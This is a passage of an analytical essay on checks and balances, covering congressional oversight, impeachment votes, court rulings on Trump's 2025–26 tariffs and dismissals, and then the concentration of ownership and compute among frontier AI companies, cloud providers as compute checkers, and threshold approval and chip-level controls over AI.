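| Senate | 1 | 23 |
| House | 5 | 26 |

The Senate estimate rose after the amendment, as predicted, but the House estimate rose almost as much, although House elections had not changed. Lowande and Peck attribute the House's rise to the low number of investigations in the early republic. When they start the comparison in the 1890s, the House estimate is already 13 points before the amendment, while the Senate's is still close to zero. But the period after the amendment is short. Between 1913 and 1926, the president's opponents controlled the Senate in only one Congress, that of 1919 to 1921, when Republicans faced Woodrow Wilson just after a world war that left plenty of spending to investigate. The Senate estimate for this period rests on that one Congress, so it cannot separate the effect of the amendment from that of the war.

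*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) compares the oversight work of a House that Democrats controlled throughout, for two years under Trump and two under Joe Biden. Its committees held 405 hearings to oversee the executive branch in 2019 and 2020 and 323 in 2021 and 2022, a fall from 22 to 19 per cent of all hearings. The change in letters was far larger. Committees sent about three times as many oversight letters under Trump as under Biden, and the share of their letters devoted to oversight fell from 63 to 32 per cent.

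The pandemic inflated the first figure, since committees wrote letters when they could not meet. The second figure includes 82 letters from the committee on the attack of 6 January 2021, which was mostly asking about the former president, so scrutiny of the sitting president probably fell more than the totals suggest. But Trump and Biden also behaved differently in office, so comparing only these two presidents cannot show how much of the change came from party.

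Unified government does not always mean less oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report evidence for their prediction that bursts of oversight occur in the first session of unified government after a divided period, as committees review decisions made under the previous president. Hearings in 2021 did not follow this pattern and had the lowest share of oversight of the four years Reynolds and Maehr studied. Even when the bursts occur, they target the previous administration, so they do little to restrain the current one.

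More investigations do not necessarily mean better ones. Paul Light's 2016 Brookings paper examined the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012, and found that other factors predicted quality and impact better than divided government did. In *What can House Democrats accomplish with their new oversight and investigative powers?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Kriner and Schickler write that investigations lower a president's approval even when his opponents lead them. But the investigations that produced new laws had support from both parties, and presidents were more likely to make concessions when some of their own party demanded change.

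One drawback of divided government is that it was associated with about three fewer significant laws per Congress than unified government, though the total number of laws differed little, according to Benjamin Schneer in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns*.

### Four votes on impeachment

Because of the two-thirds rule, conviction nearly always needs votes from the president's own party. Trump's two impeachments show how many he lost:

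| Vote | For and against | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| House, December 2019, abuse of power | 230–197 | 0 |
| Senate, February 2020, abuse of power | 48–52 | 1 of 53 |
| House, January 2021, incitement of insurrection | 232–197 | 10 |
| Senate, February 2021, incitement of insurrection | 57–43 | 7 of 50 |

Mitt Romney was the only Republican who voted to convict Donald Trump in 2020, and the first senator ever to vote to convict a president of his own party. Likewise, none of the 45 Democratic senators voted to convict Bill Clinton in 1999. Members of either party may sincerely have judged the evidence too weak, but legislators who weighed only the evidence would not divide so neatly by party and then switch sides when the president is from the other party.

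The 2021 vote was the most bipartisan conviction vote against any president, and it followed an attack on the Capitol that had endangered the senators themselves. It still fell ten votes short. Some Republicans said that the Senate had no authority to try a former president, and with that legal argument they could avoid judging his conduct.

Of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach President Trump in 2021, four did not run again, four lost their primaries, and two kept their seats in 2022. The two who kept their seats ran in states where candidates of all parties compete in a single primary, but so did one of the four who lost. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but other members could still conclude that such a vote would put their seats at risk.

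### Do limits on leaders help democracies survive?

Evidence from other countries can show whether limits on leaders matter over decades. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) compares three kinds of power-sharing across the world from 1975 to 2015. Inclusive arrangements, such as ethnic quotas, guarantee particular groups a place in government. Dispersive arrangements, such as federalism, divide authority between territories. Constraining arrangements limit what leaders may do through independent courts, civilian control of the army and constitutional rights.

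Only constraining arrangements were consistently associated with democratic survival, whether or not the country had recently had a civil war. In a working-paper version of the study, Graham and colleagues reported that inclusive arrangements helped only after a conflict, while dispersive ones, such as federalism, made post-conflict democracies less stable. The federalism result complicates Madison's claim that dividing power between states and nation gives a "double security", at least where the regions have recently been at war.

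Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, used data on 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that those with established independent courts were less likely to move towards authoritarian rule. They did not find the same benefit from new courts, so founding one may not protect a weak democracy.

Correlations like these can arise even if courts have no effect on whether democracy survives. Suppose that in 40 of 100 countries politicians readily accept losing elections, and that democracy in each has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year, with or without independent courts. In the other 60 the chance is 5 per cent, again regardless of the courts. If 36 of the first group and 12 of the second have independent courts, the average yearly risk is 2 per cent in countries with independent courts and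 4.7 per cent in those without. Researchers can allow for a country's wealth, but no one has a good measure of politicians' willingness to lose.

Causation may also run the other way. *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence* describes a theory that rulers who expect to lose office create independent courts to protect themselves from reprisals by their successors. If so, independent courts are partly a sign that power already changes hands peacefully. Would-be autocrats may also attack courts early, as Chávez did when his allies enlarged Venezuela's Supreme Court. The weak court is then a symptom of democratic collapse, even if it looks like a cause. Leonard's *Democratic Backsliding in the American States* (2024) found that attempts to pack courts, impeach judges or change how states select them went together with other kinds of democratic decline.

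Graham and colleagues tested their results with delays of one to ten years between the institutions and the outcome, and with controls for inequality, foreign aid and state capacity. Longer delays make reverse causation less likely, but do not rule out a hidden cause that lasts for decades. Their constraining category also combines courts, armies and rights, so it provides little evidence about whether a legislature restrains a president.

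### Tariffs in the courts and in Congress, 2025–26

Trump began his second term in January 2025 with 53 Republican senators and a narrow majority in the House. Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. Levinson and Pildes would have expected little resistance from Congress. They also expected little from the courts, because judges usually uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or silently allowed. NYU Law quotes them as writing that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary".

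The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. In 2025 Trump imposed them on most of the world by declaring emergencies under a 1977 law that allows a president to "regulate" imports in a crisis. Importers and a group of states sued. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the law does not authorise tariffs. Trump had appointed two of the justices in the majority, Neil Gorsuch and Barrett. The government stopped collecting the duties, and Trump replaced them with a worldwide tariff under a 1974 law, which limits it to 15 per cent and 150 days unless Congress extends it.

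That ruling is evidence against Levinson and Pildes's pessimism about courts. Judges with life tenure do not need a party to nominate them again, and the companies that sued had money at stake. Levinson and Pildes's theory still partly explains the ruling, because the president did not have a solid majority behind him on tariffs. In April 2025 the Senate had voted 51 to 48, with four Republicans in favour, to end the emergency he used to impose tariffs on Canada, and it passed three similar resolutions that October.

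The House did not vote on such resolutions for a year. The National Emergencies Act requires a vote within a set number of calendar days, so Republican leaders passed a rule under which the days did not count toward the deadline. Elinson has this kind of procedure in mind when he describes partisanship as a product of rules. In February 2026 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat an extension of the rule, and the next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency.

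Even so, it could not have overridden a veto, which would have taken 287 of the 430 votes cast. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such powers were unconstitutional, and Congress then changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto. In this case, Congress had weaker means of resisting the president as well as a weaker motive. At the hearing on the tariffs, Gorsuch described the result as a "one-way ratchet" that moves power from Congress to the president.

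### Dismissed officials and withheld money

Congress has protected the heads of some agencies from dismissal, so that a president can remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In 2025 Trump dismissed members of that commission, of the National Labor Relations Board and of other agencies without claiming any such reason. Several of those dismissed sued, and lower courts reinstated some of them. The Supreme Court suspended those reinstatements in orders of May, July and September 2025. The three justices appointed by Democratic presidents dissented.

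The orders were provisional, and the Court heard full argument on the 1935 precedent in December 2025. The orders mattered whatever the final judgment, because an official with a fixed term loses part of it while a lawsuit lasts. For most of 2025, the labour board also had too few members to decide cases. The Court treated the central bank differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denied, and the Court let her stay in her post while it considered her case.

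The officials had a motive to resist and could do so through their lawsuits. But Congress did nothing, as a body, to defend the protections it had written.

Congress also lost out over public money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may ask Congress to cancel spending it has approved and hold the money back for 45 days while it decides, but must release it if Congress does not agree. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about 9 billion dollars for foreign aid and public broadcasting at Trump's request, by 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. At the end of August he asked it to cancel another 4.9 billion of foreign aid. That money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days ran out, so he could cancel it without a vote by holding it back until then.

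Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, called this "a clear violation of the law". Congress held no vote to prevent it. Aid organisations, which had the strongest motive to sue, won a court order requiring the administration to spend the money. The Supreme Court suspended the order by 6 to 3 on 26 September, reasoning that the 1974 act probably does not allow private groups to bring such a case. The act does allow the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, to sue. In 2025 that office found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money from several programmes, but it did not sue.

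### Which members resisted, and two readings of the rest

Some Republicans did resist, and their circumstances help explain why. Of the four Republican senators who voted against the Canadian tariffs in April 2025, Mitch McConnell was retiring, and Lisa Murkowski represents Alaska, which has no party primaries. Susan Collins represents Maine, which Trump lost, and Rand Paul has long opposed tariffs on principle. Thom Tillis announced in June 2025 that he would not run again, a day after Trump threatened to support a challenger. In January 2026, after the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the Federal Reserve's chairman, Tillis promised to oppose every nominee to the Fed's board until the matter was resolved.

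Members facing a Republican primary were under more pressure. On 8 January 2026 five Republican senators helped advance a resolution to limit military action in Venezuela. Trump said they should never be elected again. Six days later two of them reversed their votes, citing assurances from the administration, and the vice-president broke a tie to block the resolution.

Congress did act against the president's wishes when voters in both parties, including his own supporters, cared about the issue. In November 2025 the House voted 427 to 1 to make the government release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after four Republicans had joined Democrats to force a vote and Trump had dropped his opposition. Senate Republicans also refused his demand to abolish the 60-vote rule for ending debate. They expect to be in the minority again, which fits Levinson's argument that politicians protect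 rules when they cannot tell whom those rules will help.

Trump's supporters do not accept that any check has failed. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, and on their reading a commissioner he cannot dismiss uses that power without answering to any voter. They also argue that because voters chose unified government in 2024, a Congress that goes along with the president is doing what it was elected to do. Opponents answer that voters also elected a Congress to decide taxes and spending, and that its members have given up those powers because they fear their own party's voters more than they value Congress as an institution.

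One vote helps to choose between these readings. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado. Both houses had passed the bill with no recorded opposition. If members had gone along with him only because they agreed with him, they should have overridden the veto. On 8 January 2026 the House voted 248 to 177 to override, 36 votes short of two thirds. Most Republicans had changed their position on a local water project after the president objected to it.

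The removal cases fit the supporters' reading better. The justices who allowed the dismissals have life tenure, and several had doubted the 1935 precedent for years before Trump returned to office. The same Court ruled against him on tariffs, and in December 2025 it refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago while that case continued. Its majority seems to have followed its own view of the presidency, which only sometimes favours this president.

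Voters will elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. If Democrats win either chamber, Levinson and Pildes's account predicts a sharp rise in investigations from January 2027, although Congress will have the same legal powers as before.

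## Who controls frontier models, compute and deployment now

In late 2026 a few companies hold most of the frontier models, the compute and the power to decide who can use the models, and several of them own parts of their rivals. If a different set of companies controlled each of the three, each set could refuse the others, and the market would already contain something like Madison's rival offices. Shared ownership and long contracts could weaken the rivalry between AI companies without changing their legal powers, as party loyalty did with Congress and the president.

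### The holders

The table shows who held what in early December 2026.

| Developer | Whose data centres it uses | Who decides which customers get access | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Microsoft's and those of other cloud companies | OpenAI, and the clouds that resell its models | United States |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and SpaceX's, with leased ones of its own to come | Anthropic, and the clouds that resell its models | United States |
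| Google (Gemini) | Its own | Google | United States |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Its own | SpaceX | United States |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Mostly its own | Meta | United States |
| Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Their own or those of Chinese clouds | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the weights are public | China |

The American developers depend on cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and on a few chip companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, Google and Amazon design some of their own, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them.

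Five of the six rows fall under one government, whose formal powers over frontier models are limited. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models, which the National Security Agency chooses by a classified process. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, reports that officials circulated the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies and will not publish it. Taking part is voluntary, so the government can examine the models that developers share but cannot use the order to block their release. The government can refuse export licences for advanced chips, but that power mainly restrains developers abroad. A president might also try to halt a company under an emergency law, though the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests that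 judges would read such a law narrowly.

China's government has more direct control. Its Cyberspace Administration reviews models before they reach the public and, according to Stanger, negotiates the real terms privately with a few national champions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only in the European market. Under these rules, a company can train a model or use it internally without the consent of any of the three governments.

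### Companies that own, supply and compete with each other

Stanger, who would rather have civil-society bodies run AI systems, describes the industry as "centralized three times over", because the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access. That description fits Google well, and also SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which in February 2026 absorbed his AI company xAI and the data centres xAI had built around Memphis, Tennessee. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well because they rent most of their compute, although the companies they rent it from are among their largest shareholders.

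| Investor and developer | Investor's share of the developer | What the developer has committed to buy from the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 24% | 250 billion dollars |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7% | At least 110 billion dollars |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7% | At least 121.3 billion dollars |

The Microsoft figures come from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft gave up control of OpenAI and was left with about 27 per cent of the company, while OpenAI promised the extra 250 billion dollars of purchases. Microsoft's share had fallen to 25 per cent by June 2026 and 24 per cent by September. OpenAI may now use other clouds, but under an agreement of April 2026 it must keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

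The Anthropic figures are public because the company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and American law required it to publish a prospectus, a detailed account of its business and risks. Amazon lent Anthropic billions in 2023 and 2024 through notes that it can exchange for shares. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about 2.09 or 5.05 dollars a share, while public investors paid 83. Amazon has converted only some of the notes, and would own 23.8 per cent of Anthropic if it converted the rest.

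Neither Amazon's nor Google's stake in Anthropic carries ordinary votes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 per cent of the voting power.

Seven suppliers, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, bought another 26 billion dollars of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed. Google and Nvidia each invested 10 billion. Microsoft has therefore invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia also agreed in February 2026 to invest in OpenAI, so three of the main suppliers have interests in two competing developers.

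Anthropic must pay its minimum commitments to three cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These minimums total 276.2 billion dollars, including 44.9 billion for Microsoft, and equal about four years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to 120.5 billion dollars of computing from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX sells Anthropic the capacity to run Claude while developing Grok to compete with it. Published estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from 542 billion dollars to nearly 900 billion, partly because only some include leases of chips and data centres.

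Nvidia has also moved into distribution. Hugging Face runs the website where developers most often publish models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for 12.93 billion dollars and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). That promise could prove to be a parchment barrier if Nvidia later found it profitable to favour models that run best on its own chips.

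### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A dispute between OpenAI and SpaceX shows what one company can achieve by refusing to supply another. Programmers use Cursor to write software with help from several companies' AI models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI could do this because its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. As examples, it said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own on their outputs. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability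 for how people used Astra, its most capable model, and that Cursor would receive no future models in the meantime.

OpenAI also had less public-spirited reasons. SpaceX sells a competing model, and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost in May. Mixed motives are acceptable by Madison's standard as long as they push the company towards the right result.

The threat was modest. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic and that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still have reached OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Anthropic was ready to gain from the quarrel. Its co-founder Tom Brown said it would keep increasing the compute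 behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said it had obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

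This is countervailing power of the kind Galbraith described, exercised under a contract. By OpenAI's account it worked, since SpaceX accepted tighter terms and programmers kept their tool. But OpenAI had no duty to use its power for the public, and could have dropped its objection for a higher price. The programmers had no part in either company's decision. Outsiders can't judge whether the new terms deal with the risk OpenAI raised in August, when it refused to give Cursor its future models, because OpenAI has not published those terms. It did publish its reasons for leaving, much as a president who vetoes a bill must send Congress written objections, which Congress enters in its public journal.

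### Applying the four conditions

OpenAI met Madison's conditions reasonably well in that dispute. SpaceX had no say in who ran OpenAI, the contract allowed OpenAI to refuse, fear of copying gave it a motive to do so, and both companies accepted the authority of the courts. The relationship between a developer and the cloud company that hosts its models is less promising.

Developers are fairly independent in the appointment of their managers. Amazon and Google cannot vote Anthropic's managers out, and Microsoft no longer controls OpenAI. The check within Anthropic is weaker. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to guard the company's public mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The question of independence hardly arises at Google, where the same management runs the models, the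 chips and the cloud.

The developers depend more on others for what they need to operate. Anthropic warned investors, Forlini reports, that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete with it better. Anthropic is responding by using its own software to spread its work across four makers' chips, and by leasing data centres that outside partners will build and manage, at a rent of 125.2 billion dollars over five years. This protects Anthropic from its rivals, but it also takes away some of their power to refuse it, which weakens any check they might provide as suppliers.

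A cloud company can resist a developer by ending its compute contract, which is a powerful but crude measure. A presidential veto stops one bill and leaves Congress free to pass others, whereas ending a compute contract also stops the customer's harmless work, and the supplier may owe damages if the contract does not allow it to leave. Governments might give cloud companies narrower powers and duties as enforcers of public rules, but at present the companies' refusals mostly protect their own business. They also cannot refuse compute to a developer that owns its own.

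### Would a part-owner refuse its customer?

Suppose Amazon considered cutting off Anthropic. It might win customers for its own models, worth *G*. It would lose its profit on sales to Anthropic, *P*, and some of the value of its shares. If it holds *n* shares and the cutoff lowers their price by *f*, then refusing pays only when

*G* > *P* + *nf*.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by $1.8 billion. The shares traded at around $99 on their first day. If a cutoff lowered the price by $20, Amazon would lose about $38 billion and Google $36 billion, on top of the lost sales. If Amazon had converted all its notes, it would lose about $70 billion. A supplier with no shares would lose only the sales, *P*.

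The formula also leaves out the public. Amazon gains most from refusing when Anthropic is a strong competitor and least when Anthropic is a profitable customer with a dangerous product, so its private interest gives it a reason to refuse in some of the wrong cases.

Ownership does give suppliers more reason than ordinary suppliers have to want Anthropic to be careful. If a disaster involving Claude took 50 dollars off the share price, Amazon would lose 95 billion dollars. But this motive covers only harms that investors would notice and punish. A harmful use that stayed hidden, or that raised profits, would make Amazon's shares more valuable.

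Microsoft has a similar difficulty with OpenAI. It received 10 billion dollars from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of its revenue. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. OpenAI also owed it 7.2 billion dollars for earlier business. Like Virginia's judges, Microsoft would be resisting one of its paymasters, and an executive who proposed cutting off OpenAI would have to explain how to replace that income.

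Purchase commitments also weaken the developer's own motive for restraint. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) shows that Anthropic owes cloud providers much of its commitment regardless of demand, while its customers can mostly leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told investors. Delaying a release is expensive for such a developer, though payments fall due only as the providers deliver the capacity, which gives it some slack if construction runs late.

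Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, although it will admit outside evaluators. If it did slow down alone, it would be worse off and hardly change the outcome, like a group that challenges the ruler alone in Weingast's game.

### Which rules bind them all

The companies are subject to some common rules. American courts enforce their contracts, competition law limits what they may agree with one another, and securities law required Anthropic to disclose dependencies it might have preferred to keep private. These rules protect investors and trading partners, but they do little to regulate who may hold a dangerous capability or what a company must do before using one internally.

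Contracts also fail one part of the fourth condition. Neither party can change a contract alone, but the two can change it together without asking anyone else, as OpenAI and SpaceX did. No third office had the Senate's power to refuse the bargain.

The government's early-access framework has a different weakness, which is that its rules are secret. Neither rival companies nor voters can tell whether a developer has broken them or whether officials have favoured one developer over another, so they cannot reach the agreement about violations that Weingast's groups needed.

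### The case that competition is enough

Some people would say that a constitution is unnecessary because several strong laboratories already compete and none can dominate the rest. The argument resembles Dahl's about independent social groups. The Cursor case supports it, since customers could turn to other models and OpenAI's threat affected only a twentieth of the traffic. Microsoft's exclusive hold on OpenAI has also loosened, and Anthropic can move work between suppliers. But compute is scarce, so a developer that lost one supplier might not quickly find another. Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

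Alex Chalmers, quoted in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs*, offers a more careful version, which he calls countervailing power. He wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern how people use AI in the fields they know. Developers would have to satisfy many authorities and could not simply capture one regulator. Chalmers concedes that checks on deployment, however many, cannot fix the concentration among the few laboratories that produce the most capable models.

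Competition for customers also leaves each company in sole charge of its own models. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model to the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that a single private firm made it with no public deliberation. Anthropic did not need any rival's consent, and would not have needed it to release the model to everyone.

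A customer in a market needs only one supplier to agree, whereas a bill under Madison's design normally needs the agreement of every office with a veto. Suppose five developers each refuse a dangerous request nine times out of ten, and decide independently. A customer who asks all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one to agree. If the customer needed all five to agree, the chance would be one in 100,000.

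The same rule would often block harmless requests. If each developer granted those nine times out of ten, a customer in a competitive market would almost always succeed, while one who needed unanimous consent would fail 41 per cent of the time. Competition therefore protects people well against a company that withholds something useful but poorly against one that supplies something dangerous, and adding competitors makes the second problem worse.

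## Dividing control of compute and model weights among several keyholders

Under threshold approval, an act needs the consent of at least *k* of *n* keyholders, such as three of five. This is a compromise between a market, where one willing developer is enough, and a rule that every developer must agree. It works only for things the keyholders can lock, which in AI means chips and, with more difficulty, weights.

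### Why chips are easier to lock than weights

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. An increase that large would take tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, so a regulator would have only a handful of very large companies to watch.

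A chip can be in only one place, so if control over it fails, officials can still find it and seize it. Weights are a file, and a thief who copies them leaves the original where it was, so the owner may not notice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the thief could then strip out the model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. Controls on weights therefore have to work every time.

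Chips are easy to count only while a few large data centres hold most of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent chips through the cloud. That would give the cloud companies more power, so someone would have to check their power as well.

### The cloud company as a checker

Airlines have to check who their passengers are and refuse to carry some of them, and banks have to keep records that help to stop illegal flows of money. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed similar duties for cloud companies whose customers build frontier models. The scheme would work roughly like this:

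1. Before renting out a large number of chips, the cloud company finds out who the customer is.
2. It records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which its billing system mostly does already.
3. From these records and basic technical data, it estimates whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the work has used.
4. It compares the estimate with what the customer has told the regulator.
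5. If the two conflict, it reports the customer and can cut off service.

The company can count a customer's compute without reading the customer's data. If 20,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 90 days, the customer has used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the 10²⁶ that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. But the company could not tell what data went into the model, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

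A 2023 executive order from President Biden called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A narrower rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo.

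The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The seller must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.

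The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it was still not law in early December.

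A cloud provider acting as a checker does worst on independence. Google, SpaceX and Meta run their own data centres, so the checker and the developer would be the same company. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover this internal use too, which would give a regulator information but would not create a rival to check the company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from outside companies, though several of those companies own shares in one or both of them.

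Cloud companies have strong but blunt control over AI training, and a law could make that control more precise by letting a company stop one training run without ending the whole contract.

The law can also supply a motive. A data centre that breaks the November rule risks losing its supply of chips, and Nvidia has become wary too. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* cites a CNBC report, which Reuters could not verify, that Nvidia told buyers it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. An employee whose report led to a fine of 300 million dollars could receive 30 to 90 million, which would give them the kind of personal motive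 Madison wanted.

These motives all concern foreign customers. The November rule does not require cloud companies to check what American developers train. The common rules are also incomplete, because developers could move to countries with laxer ones. Heim and colleagues say the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose an act needs the consent of three out of five keyholders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of capture, meaning that someone with bad intentions has bribed, threatened or replaced the keyholder. If captures are independent, the chance that exactly three keyholders are captured is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, because there are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five. Adding the small chances of four and five captures gives about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder.

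If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one interest, such as a common owner, controls all five keyholders, the chance of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 per cent, nearly seven times as high.

Holders can also block an act that ought to go ahead. If three of five must consent, three refusals stop it. In general, if *k* of *n* must consent, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop it. The last column of the table assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being absent or obstructive.

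| Consents needed out of five | Chance that captured holders can force an act | The same, with a 5% chance of common control | Chance that holders can block a legitimate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.04% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% | 41% |

Raising *k* from three to five makes deadlock very likely but hardly improves safety, because the risk of capture can't fall below the 5 per cent chance of common control. Adding holders doesn't help much either, since the risk is still about 5.3 per cent with seven holders and four consents. Halving the chance of common control while keeping five holders would lower the risk to about 3.3 per cent, so making the holders more independent helps more than adding keys.

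The right *k*, the number of keyholders who must approve an act, depends on whether wrongly approving the act would be worse than wrongly blocking or delaying it. Nobody can undo the release of weights, so a release justifies a high threshold, while an urgent security fix calls for a low one. If each of the five keyholders had an independent 30 per cent chance of being unreachable overnight, a rule that needed three of them would delay the fix 16 per cent of the time.

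### Chips that enforce agreed limits

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the approval rule into the chips themselves:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip pass through it.
2. If someone tampers with the case, a separate circuit erases the secret key that identifies the chip. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.
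3. The guarantee processor checks the chip's work against a set of rules, such as a limit on the compute used to train one model, and blocks work that breaks them.
4. To change the rules, the approvers sign an update with their own secret keys. The processor installs it only if it carries enough signatures.
5. Each update expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months. If nobody has installed a new one by then, the chip stops.

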